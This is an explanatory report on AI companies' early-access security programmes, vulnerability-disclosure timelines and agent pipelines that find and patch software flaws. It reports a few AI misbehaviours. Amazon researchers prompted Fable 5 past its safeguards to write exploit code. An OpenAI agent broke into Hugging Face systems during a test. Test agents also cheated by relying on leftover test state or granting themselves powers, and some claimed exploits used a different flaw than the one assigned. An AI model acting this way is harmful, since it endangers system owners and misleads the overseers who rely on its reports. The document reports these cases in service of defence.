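# Early access to powerful AI models for finding and fixing software flaws

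## Software flaws, patches and who learns of them first

Through an early-access programme in computer security, an AI company gives vetted defenders a model, or a less restricted version of one, that the public cannot use. The defenders are software makers, security firms and maintainers of open-source code (code that anyone may read and reuse), and they use the model to find and repair flaws in software. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with around 50 companies and organisations, as KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* reported, after judging its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too easy to misuse for general release. OpenAI runs a comparable scheme called Daybreak. Both companies hope that defenders can repair important software before attackers have models of similar strength. Whether they can depends partly on how flaws are found, who learns of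 them first and how repairs reach users.

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that an attacker could use to do something the owner did not allow. Most mistakes, such as a button drawn in the wrong place, are bugs but not vulnerabilities. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a handbook from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the handling of a flaw into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. A flaw in cURL, a free tool that moves data across the internet and runs inside cars and medical devices, went through all these stages.

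### A flaw in cURL

Daniel Stenberg, cURL's lead developer, wrote this flaw himself. In *How I made a heap overflow in curl*, Stenberg (2023) recounted that on 14 February 2020 he merged a rewrite of the code that connects cURL to a proxy, a server that passes traffic along. The code had a special rule for host names too long for the proxy to accept. After the rewrite, cURL could stop applying that rule partway through a slow connection and copy the long name into a block of memory too small to hold it. The excess overwrote adjacent memory, a type of mistake that attackers have long used to crash programs or take control of them.

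The flaw in cURL, which has more than twenty billion installations, went unnoticed for 1,315 days. The cURL team repeatedly ran several automatic code analysers during that time, but none of them flagged the function. Throughout that period the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know of or has not yet fixed. Anyone who found it could have written an exploit, which is code or a procedure that turns a vulnerability into a working attack.

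In 2023 a contributor, Jay Satiro, reported the flaw, analysed it and wrote the patch, the code change that fixed it. He earned 4,660 dollars, the largest reward paid for a cURL flaw up to that point.

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how cURL handles such a report. The report stays private between the reporter and cURL's security team, which at the time consisted of seven maintainers. (A maintainer is a person or team responsible for a piece of software, often an unpaid volunteer in open source.) The team first triages the report, checking whether the flaw is real, new and serious, and deciding what to fix first. It rejects most reports at this stage. For the rest, the team and the reporter agree on a severity rating of low, medium, high or critical. The flaw Satiro found was rated high. Of about eighty flaws the team had confirmed over roughly five years,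 only two were rated above medium.

How the team releases a fix depends on the flaw's severity rating. It adds the fix for a low or medium flaw to the public code early, without mentioning security, and the fix ships in the next release, at most 56 days later. It holds back the fix for a high or critical flaw until about 48 hours before the release, and cannot hold it longer because cURL's whole test system runs on public code. About a week before the release, the team privately warns the makers of Linux distributions, the packaged versions of Linux that most of its users install. On release day it publishes an advisory and a CVE record, a public, numbered entry for one known vulnerability. For Satiro's flaw, the team also shortened the release cycle to 28 days, and version 8.4.0 came out in October 2023.

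A fix protects users only once they have downloaded and installed it, a point that Willis (2025), of Google's security research team Project Zero, made about products built from other companies' parts. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible in public code and users having it installed. Counts of "patched" flaws usually don't account for this gap. For example, Anthropic's dashboard of flaws found by its models counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, and the company warns that this does not guarantee wide installation (Anthropic, 2026).

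### The 90-day custom and its assumptions

Coordinated disclosure means telling the software's maker about a flaw privately and publishing it later, customarily after about 90 days. For more than a decade, Google's researchers let the maker choose the publication date, but many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed, according to Project Zero (2019). Project Zero, a Google team, therefore set a 90-day deadline. If the maker shipped a patch in time, the team published the details 30 days after the patch. If not, it published at the deadline, with up to 14 days' grace for a fix that was nearly ready. Makers had only seven days to fix flaws that attackers were already using. By 29 July 2025, the team had counted 2,131 flaws under the 90-day rule and published 95 of them without a patch available, so makers had met the deadline about 95.5% of the time.

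The wait after a patch varies more. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the industry convention at around 45 days, which was also Anthropic's own rule. Project Zero allowed 30 days, and so does the security firm Trail of Bits.

The two waits depend on different assumptions. The 90-day wait is safe to the extent that nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. Project Zero's researchers had evidence of attackers finding the same flaws, and gave that as a reason for having a deadline, but they thought it infrequent enough to justify allowing three months for a careful repair. The safety of the wait after a patch depends on how long it takes to develop an exploit from it. A patch shows where the mistake was, and as long as skilled people needed days or weeks to turn that into an exploit, users had that time to update.

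Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, argued in 2026 that neither assumption still holds. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes his cases. He reported a critical flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks, which made him wonder how many others had found it and kept quiet. He then used a language model to turn published patches for React, a widely used web framework, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. These are anecdotes, and the React exploit could only knock a service offline, but they illustrate how both assumptions can fail.

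Another weakness in the custom is that a waiting period that starts when the original code is fixed can end before most users have a patch to install. One example is "Copy Fail", a flaw in the core of Linux that Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori found with the firm's AI tool. It had been in the code since 2017 and let anyone with an ordinary account take over the machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher* gave its severity as 7.8 out of 10 on the common scale, which counts as high. Lee reported the flaw on 23 March 2026, and the main Linux code was fixed on 1 April. Theori published on 29 April, 28 days after the fix, which is close to Project Zero's usual interval. Techzine's *Linux distributions worldwide targeted by the Copy Fail exploit* described anger among Linux developers because a working exploit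 was public before the distributions had rolled out the patch. Nobody had given the distributions the customary private warning.

Two organisations that report many software flaws changed their disclosure rules in November 2026. Silvanovich (2026) announced Project Zero's change on 13 November in *Policy and Disclosure*. Her team now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, and she proposed treating the time from patch to exploit as zero, which she called "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later. It cited a rising rate of rediscovery, without giving a figure, and models' new ability to help write fixes.

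| Policy | In force | Time before publication | Extra wait once a patch exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, old | 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days |
| Silvanovich, Project Zero | from 13 November 2026 | 90 days | none |
| | from 2 February 2027 | 60 days | none |
| | from 3 January 2028 | 30 days | none |
| Anthropic, old | reports made before 2027 | 90 days | about 45 days |
| Anthropic, new | reports made from 1 January 2027 | 30 days if high or critical, otherwise 45 | 30 days |

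Under its new rule, Project Zero publishes details of a flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, currently 90, whatever the maker has done. This sometimes means a longer wait, since a flaw patched on day 10 used to become public on day 40 and now becomes public on day 90. But the longest ordinary wait has dropped from 120 days to 90.

The two organisations also disagree on substance. Anthropic still gives users 30 days after a patch, while Silvanovich thinks such a pause gives them "a false sense of secrecy". Anthropic allows more time for less serious flaws, but Silvanovich objects that severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. She did accept software makers' argument that cutting Project Zero's deadline immediately would put unfixed flaws in attackers' hands while the makers were still speeding up their repairs, so Project Zero is shortening it in steps. The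 security researcher Marcus Hutchins objected even to that pace, and ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quoted his prediction that maintainers will "burn out and give up".

### What each side has

A tool that finds flaws gives everyone who runs it the same location in the code and the same account of what goes wrong there. Maintainers need this information to write a patch, and attackers need it to write an exploit. The people who find flaws can't be neatly divided by motive either. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, written for maintainers, acknowledges that a finder may have reasons not to report a flaw, sometimes including money.

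Finding a flaw and building an attack that exploits it are separate steps. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told KIOS in April 2026 that the leading companies' models would not build the attack. Safeguards are mostly what stops them, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that keep a model from helping with attacks, since Anthropic held Mythos Preview back partly because of its skill at writing exploits. Safeguards are much weaker protection in an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. Stamos expected real trouble once open-weight models caught up.

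Defenders start with several advantages. The maker of a closed product can let a model read the source code, while an outsider has to work from the finished program, which is much harder to read. The maker can also run thousands of trials on its own test systems without alerting anyone. Only the maker can change the code, and one good patch removes a flaw, and sometimes similar ones, for every user who installs it.

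Attackers' advantages come mostly from having less work to do. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, can choose when to strike, and doesn't need anyone's agreement or have to worry about breaking customers' systems. Defenders have to separate real reports from false ones, write a fix that breaks nothing, and get millions of people to install it.

In open source, defenders have an even smaller lead because attackers can read the same code. Defenders keep only the right to change the code and any head start they get from private reporting. A public patch can end that head start. Project Zero regards a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to publishing the flaw, whether or not it is labelled as a security fix, so cURL takes a calculated risk when it quietly fixes lesser flaws early. An early-access programme gives defenders another kind of head start, because they can search for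 flaws during months when attackers cannot search equally well.

### From random input to language models

Automated searches for software flaws predate powerful AI models. In the late 1980s Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had students feed random characters to ordinary Unix programs, and many of the programs crashed. The technique, called fuzzing, became a standard defence, and since 2016 Google has run it continuously on open-source projects for free. Fuzzing is good at finding inputs that crash a program. It is much less effective at finding errors that produce wrong behaviour without a crash, such as the logic error that cURL fixed in December 2024 after nearly 25 years, according to OSnews' *A twenty five year old curl bug*.

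Language models offered a way to read code for meaning. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to August 2025, in which teams built systems to find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, including cURL. Theori, which later found Copy Fail, took third place. Google's Big Sleep, a joint effort of Project Zero and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, used a model to look for flaws that developers had introduced by accident. In late 2024 it found one in SQLite, a database built into most phones, before the faulty code reached an official release.

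The first effect of AI on maintainers was a rise in bogus security reports. Stenberg told KIOS that cURL received 185 security reports in 2025, about twice as many as the year before, and that fewer than 5% described a real security problem. He was convinced that AI had written the bogus ones, which used 400 lines where a person would have needed 50, and he stopped paying rewards.

Then, within a few months, the reports became good. New models had come out in late 2025, and by April 2026 Stenberg said that almost all the bad reports had gone, although there were more reports than ever. About one in ten described a vulnerability, and most of the rest described real bugs. In the first three months of the year his team fixed more vulnerabilities than in all of 2024 or all of 2025. Using AI himself, he found over 100 bugs in code that people and conventional analysers had already checked. Maintainers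 of Linux saw a similar change. This is one person's account of one project, but Stenberg had spent the previous year complaining about AI reports and had no reason to overpraise them. He was less impressed by the models' fixes, and thought that writing a fix had never been the slow part. He said the time goes into working out what the problem is and agreeing that it is one.

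## The early-access programmes and their rules

Anthropic picked software that very many people depend on and invited the organisations that maintain it to join its programme. OpenAI instead loosened its models' safeguards for people who could show who they were and that their work was defensive. Both companies changed their rules several times during 2026, and by the autumn the two programmes were far more alike than they had been in April.

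### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven outside partners. Nine were technology or security companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chip and network equipment makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, Claude Mythos Preview, and could use it to scan open-source code as well as their own. Anthropic attributes the general-purpose model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws to its strength in coding and reasoning, so the company could not easily sell a model that was as good at coding and reasoning but lacked this skill.

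Members paid nothing at first because Anthropic provided up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, Mythos Preview would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (AI companies bill by the token, a fragment of a word). Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source organisations, with $2.5 million going to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

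Membership was by invitation, and organisations spent the next two months lobbying for a place, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Until then, sectors such as power, water, healthcare and communications had been thinly represented. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack on the code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet its security requirements before they got the model.

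Anthropic did not publish the names of the organisations it added, so outsiders cannot check how well they fit that criterion. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* names only two, Netskope and Rubrik, citing unnamed sources.

Security professionals left out of Glasswing could apply to a separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. According to Anthropic, the program in its original form was free, required members to let the company retain their data, and relaxed safeguards only on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models.

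### The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

When it expanded Glasswing on 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos Preview, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. But on 9 June it released two versions of one such model, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing members. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers check each conversation for potentially harmful security requests and block them, and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

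Three days later both versions were unavailable because of a US government order. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and barred every foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 22 June, Constellation Research wrote in *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners* that they "remain sidelined".

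Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, and it identified a number of flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a great deal of business at stake in the dispute, and its account can't be checked against the government's letter, which gave no details.

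Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, and accepted that it would also block harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed blocked (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Glasswing members outside the US were still waiting for Mythos 5 at that point.

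The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so members could presumably fall back on Mythos Preview. But customers who had planned around the newer models lost them overnight, and *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) described frustration across the security industry. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

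A Mythos-class model became available to the public nine weeks after Glasswing began, but only for three days. It has been on general sale since the twelfth week. Glasswing members kept their lead over Anthropic's other customers for longer in security work, because Fable 5's classifiers block much of that work and Anthropic has never put the less restricted version on general sale.

### Anthropic's three tiers

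On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program into one scheme with three levels of access, which it announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). All three levels include the same models: Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and their successors. The levels differ in how much security work the safeguards allow. In April only about 50 organisations had a Mythos model, and now even a volunteer who maintains a single open-source project can apply for access to one.

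Many people need no special access. Anthropic's public models will still review code, patch known flaws, look for flaws in source code that the user owns and triage security alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reported.

Defense Access also covers incident response, malware analysis and testing whether a suspected flaw is real. It suits company security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, maintainers and independent researchers. Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, gives the detailed terms. Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, while organisations supply their registration details and confirm that they protect their accounts. All applicants describe their security work. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. From 15 December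 2026, members must also use phishing-resistant login methods and can no longer use long-lived access keys.

Red Team Access covers penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weak points) and writing exploits. Only organisations may apply, and each can enrol at most 75 people. Anthropic requires evidence that the applicant does this work professionally, such as a recent credit in a CVE record or a recognised testing accreditation. A small firm with neither can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can document a recent job. Members must also run background checks on staff and control the devices they use. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, though high demand has caused delays.

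Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and a limit of 25 people per organisation. It is for authorised tests of systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews every applicant in collaboration with the US government and has no set deadline for doing so. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify. Applicants must show that they are authorised to attack such systems in a test, and list what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new review for the models they already used. This is a slightly odd fit, since Anthropic had chosen them mainly for the code they look after.

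Every tier bans some activities, including mass destruction of data, attacks that knock services offline, extortion and interference in elections. Red Team members are also blocked in real time if they try to deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems. In Anthropic's own trial, Opus 5.5 completed 34 of 50 attack exercises with Red Team settings and 4 with Defense settings.

Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse, and the default period for Mythos models is 30 days. This is a drawback for security teams, whose prompts may describe unfixed flaws. Organisations that already had an exemption for the most capable models can keep it for internal work, and Anthropic plans a system that would let eligible customers hold the data in cloud storage they control. A member that wants to use the models on behalf of clients needs separate approval for each service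 or product, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI began earlier, on 5 February 2026, when *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced a pilot built around GPT-5.3-Codex, then the company's most capable model for security work. OpenAI explained that a request like "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from a careful maintainer or from someone planning a break-in, and that filters based only on the request hinder both. It therefore checked users too, and placed fewer restrictions on those who established trust. Researchers who needed still more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group. The company set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

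By 16 April OpenAI had a dedicated security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it gave to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, so that they could examine its abilities and safeguards. OpenAI's announcement, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), also named 17 companies that had signed up to Trusted Access. Five of them (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also launch partners in Glasswing. Seven of the 17 were banks, which run a lot of software that other companies write.

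OpenAI launched Daybreak in May (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools*). Daybreak includes the models, the access checks and a code-scanning tool called Codex Security. In June, OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to verified defenders whose authorised work required it. It wrote in *Daybreak* (2026) that most defenders should still start with the ordinary GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access. By then it had also made access agreements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and institutions of the European Union.

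The June announcement also introduced Patch the Planet, a programme for open-source projects that OpenAI founded with Trail of Bits. More than 30 projects, including cURL, had agreed to take part. OpenAI pays expert researchers to ask maintainers about their priorities, then check every finding and proposed patch and remove duplicates before anything reaches the project. Maintainers also receive ChatGPT subscriptions, credits and conditional access to Codex Security. Having outsiders sort the reports is a response to the flood of bad ones that Stenberg had complained about.

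The present tiers date from 10 August, when OpenAI published *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters that screen ordinary users' security requests. The model still refuses many requests because OpenAI trained it to. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to do better at some specialised tasks. In OpenAI's own test on requests for advanced attack work, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them without Blue access and 2.0% with it, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. In November OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers.

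Individuals and organisations can apply for either tier. OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and requires legal declarations. Since 1 September, it has also required individual members to log in with a physical security key. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) reported that about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak by early September.

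### Results without the model

Both companies also reach defenders who have no direct access to the models. OpenAI opened a partner programme in June and widened it in August, and security vendors and consultancies in the programme build the models into their own services. According to *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), partners may get Blue or Red, but their customers do not get the model itself.

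Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement on 21 August, letting business customers of its scanning product, Claude Security, run Mythos 5 on code they own without joining Glasswing. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from users who can steer a model directly, and that a customer who receives only a list of suggested patches cannot ask for an exploit. Attackers can use findings too, however, so the protection depends on customers scanning only their own code, a limit Anthropic did not mention.

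Google and Microsoft were launch partners in Glasswing and had access to Mythos Preview for their own defensive work. They also sell Anthropic's models to outside firms through Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. A firm that buys through either provider can use the tiers, but it must first link its cloud account and pass Anthropic's checks. Neither cloud provider decides who qualifies. Both are also working with Anthropic and Amazon on a shared scale for rating jailbreaks, the techniques that get round a model's safeguards.

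### The money

Nearly all the money in these programmes is credit on the giver's own products, including the $1 billion OpenAI announced on 3 September, its largest commitment. OpenAI wants recipients to use the credit within six months. It covers access to Daybreak, training and technical help for water and wastewater systems, the electric grid, state and local government, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source projects. The offer began in the United States, with partner countries to follow. An earlier offer, made after attacks on US water systems, was worth up to $1 million. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reported the pledge in the context of criticism OpenAI had faced since July, when one of its AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

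Anthropic added $35 million in credits in August for organisations that help open-source maintainers, so its $4 million in donations remains a small part of the total. Credits buy more than they did in April, at least at list prices. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists that newer model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost. But credits pay for scanning and drafting, and according to Stenberg, the slow part of a repair is people working out what the problem is.

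| Programme | From (2026) | Models | Who may join | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex and later models | Verified individuals and teams | Identity checks; invitation for the most permissive models |
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | 7 April | Mythos Preview, later Mythos 5 | About 50 invited organisations; about 150 more from 2 June | Security requirements; $100 million in shared credits |
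| OpenAI, Daybreak partner programme | 22 June | GPT-5.5, later Blue or Red models | Security vendors and consultancies | Customers get no direct access to the model |
| OpenAI, Patch the Planet | 22 June | Codex Security and OpenAI's advanced models | More than 30 open-source projects | Experts check findings before maintainers see them |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | 10 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | Approved individuals and organisations | Identity checks and monitoring; security keys for individuals |
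| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber for some from November | Approved individuals and organisations with advanced authorised work | As for Blue, with closer control |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | 6 October | Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and later | Individuals and organisations | Data retention; account security |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | 6 October | The same | Organisations that test by attacking | 75 people; background checks; controlled devices |
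| Anthropic, Specialized Access | 6 October | The same | Authorised testers of critical systems; former Glasswing members | 25 people; review with the US government |

### Owners of code or verified people

Glasswing's original design was practical because members could fix the flaws they found in their own products, and Anthropic had only a few dozen organisations to watch. But Anthropic alone decided whose code got priority. A hospital that runs old software, or a researcher with a long record of good reports, was not entitled to join.

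OpenAI argued in June that powerful defensive tools "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few", and its checks can cover thousands of users. The checks confirm who users are but not what they will do, so the scheme relies more on monitoring. It also admits many people who can find flaws in other people's software but cannot fix them, and maintainers have to triage the resulting reports.

Anthropic came to agree with much of this. When it expanded Glasswing in June, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the strongest tools, too many to handle by invitation. The two schemes still differ mainly in two ways. The first is that OpenAI will consider individual researchers for its upper level, Red, while Anthropic will not consider them for its own. The second is that the US government has a formal role in choosing Anthropic's most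 trusted members.

Maintainers can now request scan results without applying for access to a model or running one themselves. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects regular free scans by its strongest models. It also announced a programme that sends engineers to the operators of power, water and transport systems. The company conceded in the same announcement that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but had not yet reduced the risk of attack enough.

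## How a model finds a flaw and prepares a repair

Both companies have built their models into pipelines, fixed sequences of stages in which AI agents (models that can run programs and act on the results) pass work to one another. The agents map the code, search it for flaws, remove duplicate findings, reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the software, judge how serious it is, and write and test a patch. People then review the result, and somebody has to deploy the fix and check that it works.

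Two OpenAI projects from 2026 illustrate the stages. In mid-October the company ran a pipeline on the Linux kernel, the core program that controls the machine and decides what each user may do. It published the results on 4 November in *A thousand fewer paths to root* and announced the pipeline's model, GPT-6 Cyber, the next day. The other project, OpenAI's Defense Factory, repairs the company's own systems. It grew out of an emergency sprint that involved more than 250 people and over 100 service areas, according to OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, published in August or later. All figures for both projects come from OpenAI.

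### Mapping the code

The kernel has more than 40 million lines of code, and an attacker with only an ordinary account on the machine cannot reach much of it. A first group of agents therefore picked out the security-relevant parts that such a user can reach, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). They selected 5,034 targets containing about 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the kernel, ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* reported. The agents did not search the other 93%, so the run gives no information about flaws there.

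A company that maps its systems also has to record who looks after each one. In the Defense Factory, agents build the inventory from cloud records, deployment settings and ownership data. At first, staff had to find the right team each time an agent found something. Once the ownership data was in a form that agents could reuse, teams accepted 90.6% of the findings assigned to them. People still had to sort out the rest.

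Another problem with checking someone else's code is that projects differ on what counts as a security failure. A program may let its administrator delete any file by design, and reporting this as a flaw wastes the maintainer's time. OpenAI's scanning tool Codex Security, first offered as Aardvark, begins by reading the whole project and writing a threat model, a description of what the software must protect and from whom. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes this threat model as reflecting the AI model's understanding of the project's aims, which may be wrong. Engineers in Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for open-source projects, therefore also check findings against the project's own documents and threat model.

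### Searching

A second group of agents went through the 5,034 kernel targets and returned 2,308 suspected flaws within 12 hours. Much like a human researcher, such an agent reads the code, guesses what would happen if some input were larger or arrived earlier than the programmer expected, and writes small tests to check the guess. Codex Security also checks each new change to a project against the rest of the code, so it can catch a flaw soon after someone introduces it.

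Models can also speed up older search methods, such as fuzzing, by doing the setup. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how engineers at Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to set up fuzzing across dozens of entry points in less than a day. The firm estimated that this would have taken at least several weeks by hand. The engineers set the objectives and refined the prompts, while the model decided where to extend the tests and which weak candidates to drop.

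Another Trail of Bits system identifies the kind of mistake described in each of a set of old CVE records and looks for the same mistake in other projects. Other agents then try to reject each result as false or as a duplicate, and an engineer confirms the remaining ones. The firm also had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write the code needed to run several implementations of the same protocol on identical inputs. If their outputs differ, at least one implementation may contain a bug. Trail of Bits reported getting results within days instead of the usual weeks or months. These estimates come from a firm that OpenAI pays, but they concern preparation, which is tedious for people and easy to check.

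A search can report flaws that do not exist or miss real ones, and the misses are harder to notice. Cloudflare, whose network carries a large part of the internet's traffic, argues that a single model tends to analyze code the same way each time. It recommends using one model to search and a different one to validate the findings, and swapping the models often.

### Removing duplicates

Several agents often find the same flaw by different routes, and each reports it as new. If all these reports go to engineers, two teams may spend a day on the same line of code. OpenAI ran into this problem early in the Defense Factory, so staff stopped sending findings to teams until the agents had become better at recognising repeats. The agents eventually identified 37% of findings as duplicates.

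In the Linux run, OpenAI did much of this work after the patches existed. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* reported that it grouped the working exploits by the patch that would stop them and counted each group as one flaw. This reduced 1,169 exploits to 948 distinct flaws. Counting by patch suits maintainers, who want to know how many repairs they have to make. However, two different patches for one mistake would make it look like two flaws, and one broad patch could hide several flaws.

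A flaw may also be a duplicate because someone outside the company has already reported or fixed it, so Anthropic's reviewers and the security firms that work for it look for an existing fix before they write to a maintainer.

### Reproducing the flaw

Until it is reproduced, a finding is only an argument about what the code would do. Even a detailed and convincing argument may be wrong, for example because another part of the program rejects the dangerous input before it reaches the suspect code. To reproduce the flaw, an agent starts an isolated copy of the software, supplies the input that should trigger it, and records what happens. If the program crashes or exposes private data, a person can repeat the test and see the same result without trusting the model's reasoning.

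The method also saves human review time, the scarcest resource in the process. A maintainer may need hours to work out that a plausible report is false, whereas agents can run thousands of tests at once. OpenAI described limited review time as the main difficulty in the Linux run. The agents produced far more candidates than its researchers could review, so it needed to know which were real and which deserved attention first.

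Triage agents tried to trigger each of the 2,308 suspected kernel flaws inside virtual machines, simulated computers that staff can discard after use. In 30 hours they reproduced 1,724, or 74.7%. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reported that just 3% of the remaining 584 findings came from wrong analysis by the model. Presumably many of the others needed hardware, timing or settings that the test machines did not provide.

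The Defense Factory reproduced a far smaller share of its findings, only 19.5%. Its pool differed because it included reports from existing security tools as well as the agents' own discoveries, and because the software consisted of many interdependent services, while a kernel will start on any suitable virtual machine. Setting up the test environments became the constraint. OpenAI began with a few services that it could run repeatedly and worked through missing components until it could tell a flaw that did not reproduce from a test that had not run properly.

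After this check, the false-positive rate in the Defense Factory was 0.81%. Of 1,000 initial findings, about 195 would reproduce, and if the rate applies to those, one or two would be false. Engineers can start repairing the flaws on such a list almost immediately. But OpenAI published percentages without the underlying counts, and the low error rate applies only to findings that passed the check. Some of the 805 that did not reproduce may be real flaws. OpenAI keeps the evidence from failed and inconclusive tests with each finding, so someone can return to it later.

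Test environments need careful design because an agent can cheat without intending to. If one test leaves files or altered settings behind, the next may succeed only because of them. OpenAI therefore creates a new environment for every run and discards it afterwards. *OpenAnt* (2026), an academic paper, describes a similar six-stage pipeline that does this with containers, which are lightweight isolated spaces for running a program. The pipeline builds each container for a particular flaw. It also requires the model to assume that an attacker has no administrator rights and must get past logins and input checks. Otherwise, the model can "prove" a flaw by granting itself powers that no real attacker would have.

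An exploit can work without using the flaw the agent was assigned to test. In an early run on Linux, the agents claimed 200 exploits that gained root, the administrator account with full control of the machine. Human reviewers found that 20 of them used a different zero-day from the assigned one. Those 20 attacks were real, but they were not evidence that the assigned flaws were exploitable, and patching those flaws would not have stopped them. OpenAI tightened the agents' instructions and added an independent check that each exploit uses the intended flaw.

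### Judging severity

Reproducing a flaw shows that it exists, but maintainers also need to know what an attacker could gain from it. In the Linux run, another group of agents tried to exploit the most promising flaws on machines with the standard protections of an ordinary Linux distribution switched on. They produced 291 demonstrations that leaked information from the kernel and the 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user root access. Gaining root access this way is called privilege escalation. It requires an account on the machine or some other way of running code there, so it does not by itself let a stranger break in over the internet.

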